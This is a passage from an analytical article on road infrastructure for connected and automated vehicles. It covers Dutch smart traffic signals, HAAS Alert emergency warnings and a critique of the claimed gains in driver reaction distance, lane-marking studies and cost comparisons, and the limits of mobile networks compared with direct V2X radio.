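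Phones also send information to the signals. In the province of Zeeland, connected signals use data from apps to detect approaching traffic sooner than sensors in the road can, and then set how long they stay green (Algorithm Register's *Intelligent Traffic Control Installation (iVRI) at traffic lights* (2025)). This helps even when the driver never looks at the phone. According to another entry in the Algorithm Register, the positions are anonymised and a separate safety program can stop the normal control, leaving the lights flashing.

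Fierce Electronics' *What really works in IoT* cites Dutch authorities' figures that the programme grew from 1 million users in 2018 to 2.5 million in 2020. Direct V2X has taken much longer to reach similar numbers, even in China. But the Dutch figures do not measure how many users received signal timings or saved time. Innovation Origins counted just over 700 connected signals during the rollout, while Traffic Technology Today reported a plan to convert 2,000 to 3,000 within five years.

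Innovation Origins also says that one unnecessary stop can easily make a loaded truck burn an extra litre of diesel. That seems somewhat high. A 40-tonne truck whose engine turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into motion needs about 0.7 litres to get back to 80 km/h, and 0.3 litres to get back to 50 km/h. Even so, preventing 100 such stops a day from 80 km/h at one signal would save about 70 litres.

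Automated cars can use the same signals. In a 2018 pilot in North Holland, connected traffic lights sent automated cars the time left until they next changed and could stay green longer for them, according to the EU Urban Mobility Observatory's *Traffic lights ‘talk’ with cars in North Holland pilot* (2018).

Audi launched a commercial service of this kind in Las Vegas in 2016. The city's traffic centre supplied signal data to a company that predicted the next change, and Audi sent a countdown to the dashboard through the car's built-in modem. The countdown disappeared a few seconds before the light turned green so that drivers would look up. By early 2019 the service covered more than 4,700 American intersections. That was only about 1.3 percent of the country's signals, but more than six times the 750 roadside units, some of them virtual, that Maricopa County later planned with federal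 money. Only Audi drivers benefited, which is a drawback of leaving the service to one carmaker.

### Do alerts about emergency vehicles work?

HAAS Alert, an American company, sends warnings about stopped emergency vehicles, tow trucks and roadworks to navigation apps and connected cars. Only the senders need new equipment at first, because many drivers already have a suitable app. Maryland DOT's *HAAS Alert in Maryland* (2023) describes installing alert systems in 175 state highway vehicles. In Washington, D.C., the company helped equip 84 of the city's 470 fire and ambulance vehicles (HAAS Alert's *Preventing First Responder Collisions with Digital Alerting*).

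Mazda adopted the service in August 2026. When a Mazda driver requests roadside assistance, the system automatically warns approaching drivers who have a connected car or a compatible app (Walford, 2026, *Connected Car News*). A broken-down Mazda can therefore benefit even if no other Mazda is on the road.

HAAS Alert (2022) said it had processed more than 2 billion alerts, but that number does not show how many drivers noticed one or would otherwise have missed the hazard. The U.S. DOT's *Field Experiments in Illinois Found that Digital Alerts Increased Driver Reaction Distance* (2026) makes the more useful claim that digital alerts increased reaction distance "by four times" compared with emergency lights alone. Chace had made much the same claim to the Senate in June.

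The underlying study does not support that comparison. Talebpour, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Digital Alert Systems Associated with Emergency Response Vehicles*, filmed traffic from a helicopter as it approached a police car parked beside an Illinois motorway. In the 2025 test behind the claim, drivers in the inner lane began to slow at these distances:

| Warning | Distance before the police car |
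|---|---|
| Emergency lights and digital alerts | 400 m |
| Hazard lights only | 120 m |
| No lights or alerts | 80 m |

The department compared 400 metres with 80 metres, but the 80-metre figure was measured with a police car that had all its lights off. The researchers could not test the emergency lights without the alert that day, because the system sent one whenever the lights were on. Much of the difference may therefore come from the flashing lights.

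Two other tests did compare emergency lights with and without alerts. The alerts did not significantly change where drivers moved over in either test (p = 0.156 in 2024 and 0.20 in 2025). Drivers in the 2024 test slowed more smoothly with alerts, however. The standard deviation of speeds near the police car was about 8 miles per hour with alerts, compared with a peak of nearly 14 without them.

Alerts had a clearer effect when drivers could not see any emergency lights. With a maintenance truck on the shoulder and its lights off, alerts raised the number of lane changes per vehicle in the outer lane from 0.14 to 0.25. The most common place to change lanes moved only from 148 to 162 metres before the parked vehicles, but the overall change in where drivers changed lanes was statistically significant (p = 0.01). This suggests alerts would be most useful around a bend or in fog, where drivers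 see the lights late.

The effect on a driver who receives an alert could be larger than the average suggests. Only Waze delivered the alerts fully in 2024, and the researchers never learned how many drivers received them. If 15 percent of drivers received an alert and each changed lanes 200 metres earlier, the average would shift by only 30 metres. But the researchers ran most scenarios once, for about half an hour each, so changes in traffic could explain some of the differences. *Digital Alerting is the Next Frontier for Vehicle Safety* (Piehowski, 2024), written for HAAS Alert, promotes an earlier Purdue University study, but Talebpour and colleagues note that that study also did not separate the effect of alerts from that of emergency lights.

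*Quantifying the effectiveness of digital alert systems on Move Over compliance* (Macomber, 2026) quotes an official at Illinois's transport department as saying that the study showed a "quantifiable safety benefit". The study measured earlier and smoother reactions, which probably make crashes less likely, but it did not measure crashes.

### Dead zones and closed platforms

Mobile coverage is weakest on some of the roads where a warning would help most. Chace notes that rural areas have a disproportionate share of road deaths and sometimes lack network connections. A car at 100 km/h takes three minutes to cross a 5 km dead zone. It can download information about planned roadworks beforehand, but it can't receive a warning about a crash that happens after it loses its connection. Outages cause the same problem in cities. The San Francisco blackout, for example, also disrupted mobile service.

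Private companies also decide which warnings reach drivers. In the Illinois tests, navigation apps showed the same alert differently and at different distances, and all but one had inconsistent coverage. Even if a road authority publishes perfect data, a driver won't see a warning that their app doesn't show. With direct V2X, any compatible car within range can receive the broadcast, but the manufacturer still decides what the car does with it.

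### Does better paint help a camera?

Lane markings need no connection, but a camera has to pick them out from the road surface. Researchers often measure the difference in brightness as a contrast ratio:

(brightness of line − brightness of road) ÷ (brightness of line + brightness of road)

*Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure* (Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of an open-source driving system on an Austrian test track. On a dry road in daylight, flat lines had a contrast of 0.25, which means they were about 1.7 times as bright as the road. In simulated rain the contrast fell to 0.06, so the lines were only about 13 percent brighter. The researchers compared these flat lines with structured ones, whose raised texture lets water drain.

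| Conditions | Flat lines detected | Structured lines detected |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 88% | 76% |
| Day, rain | 71% | 81% |
| Night, dry | 87% | 84% |
| Night, glare and wet road | 56% | 87% |
| Dusk, glare and rain | 53% | 39% |

Structured lines helped a lot on a wet road at night, but they did worse at dusk with both rain and glare, and slightly worse when dry. Certad and colleagues still want them to be mandatory. Two of the four authors work for a company that makes marking materials, and the test covered only one driving system, so the results justify trying structured lines on wet roads but not repainting a whole country's roads.

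Tests on public roads suggest that ordinary lines are often good enough. In *Automated Vehicle and Pavement Marking Evaluation in Connecticut*, Shaon, Orlova and Jackson (2024) tested how well production cars detected lines before and after road crews repainted some of them. They found no apparent link between detection and a line's width, colour, contrast or reflectivity, and the cars reliably detected lines only 3 inches (7.6 cm) wide. Because of recording problems, the researchers could fully compare only five of the eight cars, so they could have missed a small effect.

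Shaon and colleagues summarise earlier American tests in which cameras detected 6-inch (15 cm) lines more easily than 4-inch (10 cm) lines on wet roads in daylight. The two findings are compatible if width matters mainly in difficult conditions. In Connecticut, cars lost the lane where a line changed from yellow to white or from solid to dashed, or where the lane was unusually wide. Some also misidentified a pavement joint or a kerb as a marking. Wider lines would not prevent most of these errors.

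A driver may not know when the car's camera has lost the lane. Yang and colleagues compared the dashboard display in 13 car models with a separate camera system on the same roads. The separate system had low confidence in 8 percent of seconds with clear markings, 13 percent with faded markings and 18 percent with low-contrast markings. The differences for faded and low-contrast markings were not significant after the researchers adjusted for other conditions. In half of the low-confidence periods that lasted at least two seconds, the car's display never showed that it had lost the lane. The figure was 54 percent for Hyundai and 10 percent for Honda, so software probably explains part of the problem. The recordings came from a collection of difficult drives, so ordinary driving should produce fewer such periods.

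Better markings may help a Level 4 car less, because it can also use lidar and a stored map to find its lane. According to Chace, researchers in Iowa have piloted an automated transit service on gravel roads with no lane markings.

### What the American manual now says

The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets national standards for signs, signals and markings in its traffic-control manual. The current version, *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), includes driving automation systems among the users for whom road authorities can design these devices. A new part on automated vehicles recommends 6-inch lines and consistent placement of signals along a road (Maryland DOT (2024)). It also recommends uniform dashes and dark contrast markings on light-coloured pavement (Caltrans, *California MUTCD 2026 Edition (DRAFT)* (2024)).

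States must adopt the national manual, but its part on automated vehicles does not require them to change their roads for these vehicles, as TxDOT's version makes clear. This caution seems reasonable given the mixed test results. Connecticut's transport department, which requested the study by Shaon and colleagues, did not want driver assistance to depend on the department's ability to keep every road in perfect condition.

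### Why paint escapes the deadlock

Every driver can use lane markings, so their equipment rate in the adoption model is close to 100 percent from the first day. Minnesota is adopting 6-inch lane lines mainly for human drivers. In MnDOT's *Examining Driver Preferences for Lane Line Patterns and Widths* (2025), 56 people drove past different patterns and preferred dashes 6 inches wide and 12.5 feet (3.8 metres) long. The old dashes, 4 inches wide and 10 feet long, were among the lowest-rated. The new pattern uses almost twice as much paint, but it became the state's standard for new and repainted roads in 2026.

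Wider lines may also prevent crashes. ForConstructionPros' *Study: Wider Line Markings Make Highways Safer* reports that wider edge lines reduced total crashes by 15 to 30 percent and returned $33 to $55 for every dollar spent. Even if the true return were a tenth of that, a road authority could justify the paint without counting any benefit to automated cars.

By a rough estimate, widening lane lines costs far less than installing roadside units. If a two-lane road has three continuous 4-inch lines, and the authority repaints them every two years at $1 per metre each, they cost $15,000 per km over ten years. Making them 6 inches wide adds at most about $7,500. A roadside unit with a range of 300 metres in each direction costs $20,000 to $52,000 over the same period, or about $33,000 to $87,000 per km of continuous coverage. The two do different jobs, but the paint works for every driver,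 not just those in equipped cars.

Road authorities also need to find worn lines before they can repaint them. Chace says that Hawaii saves over $900,000 a year by inspecting its roads with software that can check dashcam video for poorly visible lane lines, damage and debris.

Other passive road aids face the same deadlock. At the 1997 demonstration in San Diego, Ohio State University's cars followed a radar-reflective stripe, while other cars followed buried magnets. In 2017, Michigan and the manufacturer 3M tried signs on Interstate 75 that looked normal to drivers but carried codes for infrared cameras. A suitable sensor can detect such features even in snow or darkness. But a carmaker has little reason to add the sensor or software until many roads have these features, and human drivers gain nothing from a code they cannot see.

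### What still needs a roadside sensor or direct radio

A mobile network can deliver a warning about a pedestrian behind a van only if something has detected the pedestrian. The pedestrian's phone could report its position, but an error of a few metres would make someone waiting on the pavement seem to be in the road, and a small child may have no phone. A passing car could share what its cameras detect, but only if it happened to be in the right place, whereas a roadside sensor can monitor the same spot all day.

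Once a sensor has detected the pedestrian, the warning must reach the car quickly. A mobile network with a nearby server may be fast enough, as in Ulm. Direct radio needs neither that server nor a mobile operator's cooperation, but the car must have an onboard unit.

Direct radio can also work where there is no mobile service. On a remote mountain road, a battery-powered roadside unit could warn an approaching car of a rockfall beyond the next bend, as long as a sensor had detected the rocks and the car had a compatible radio.
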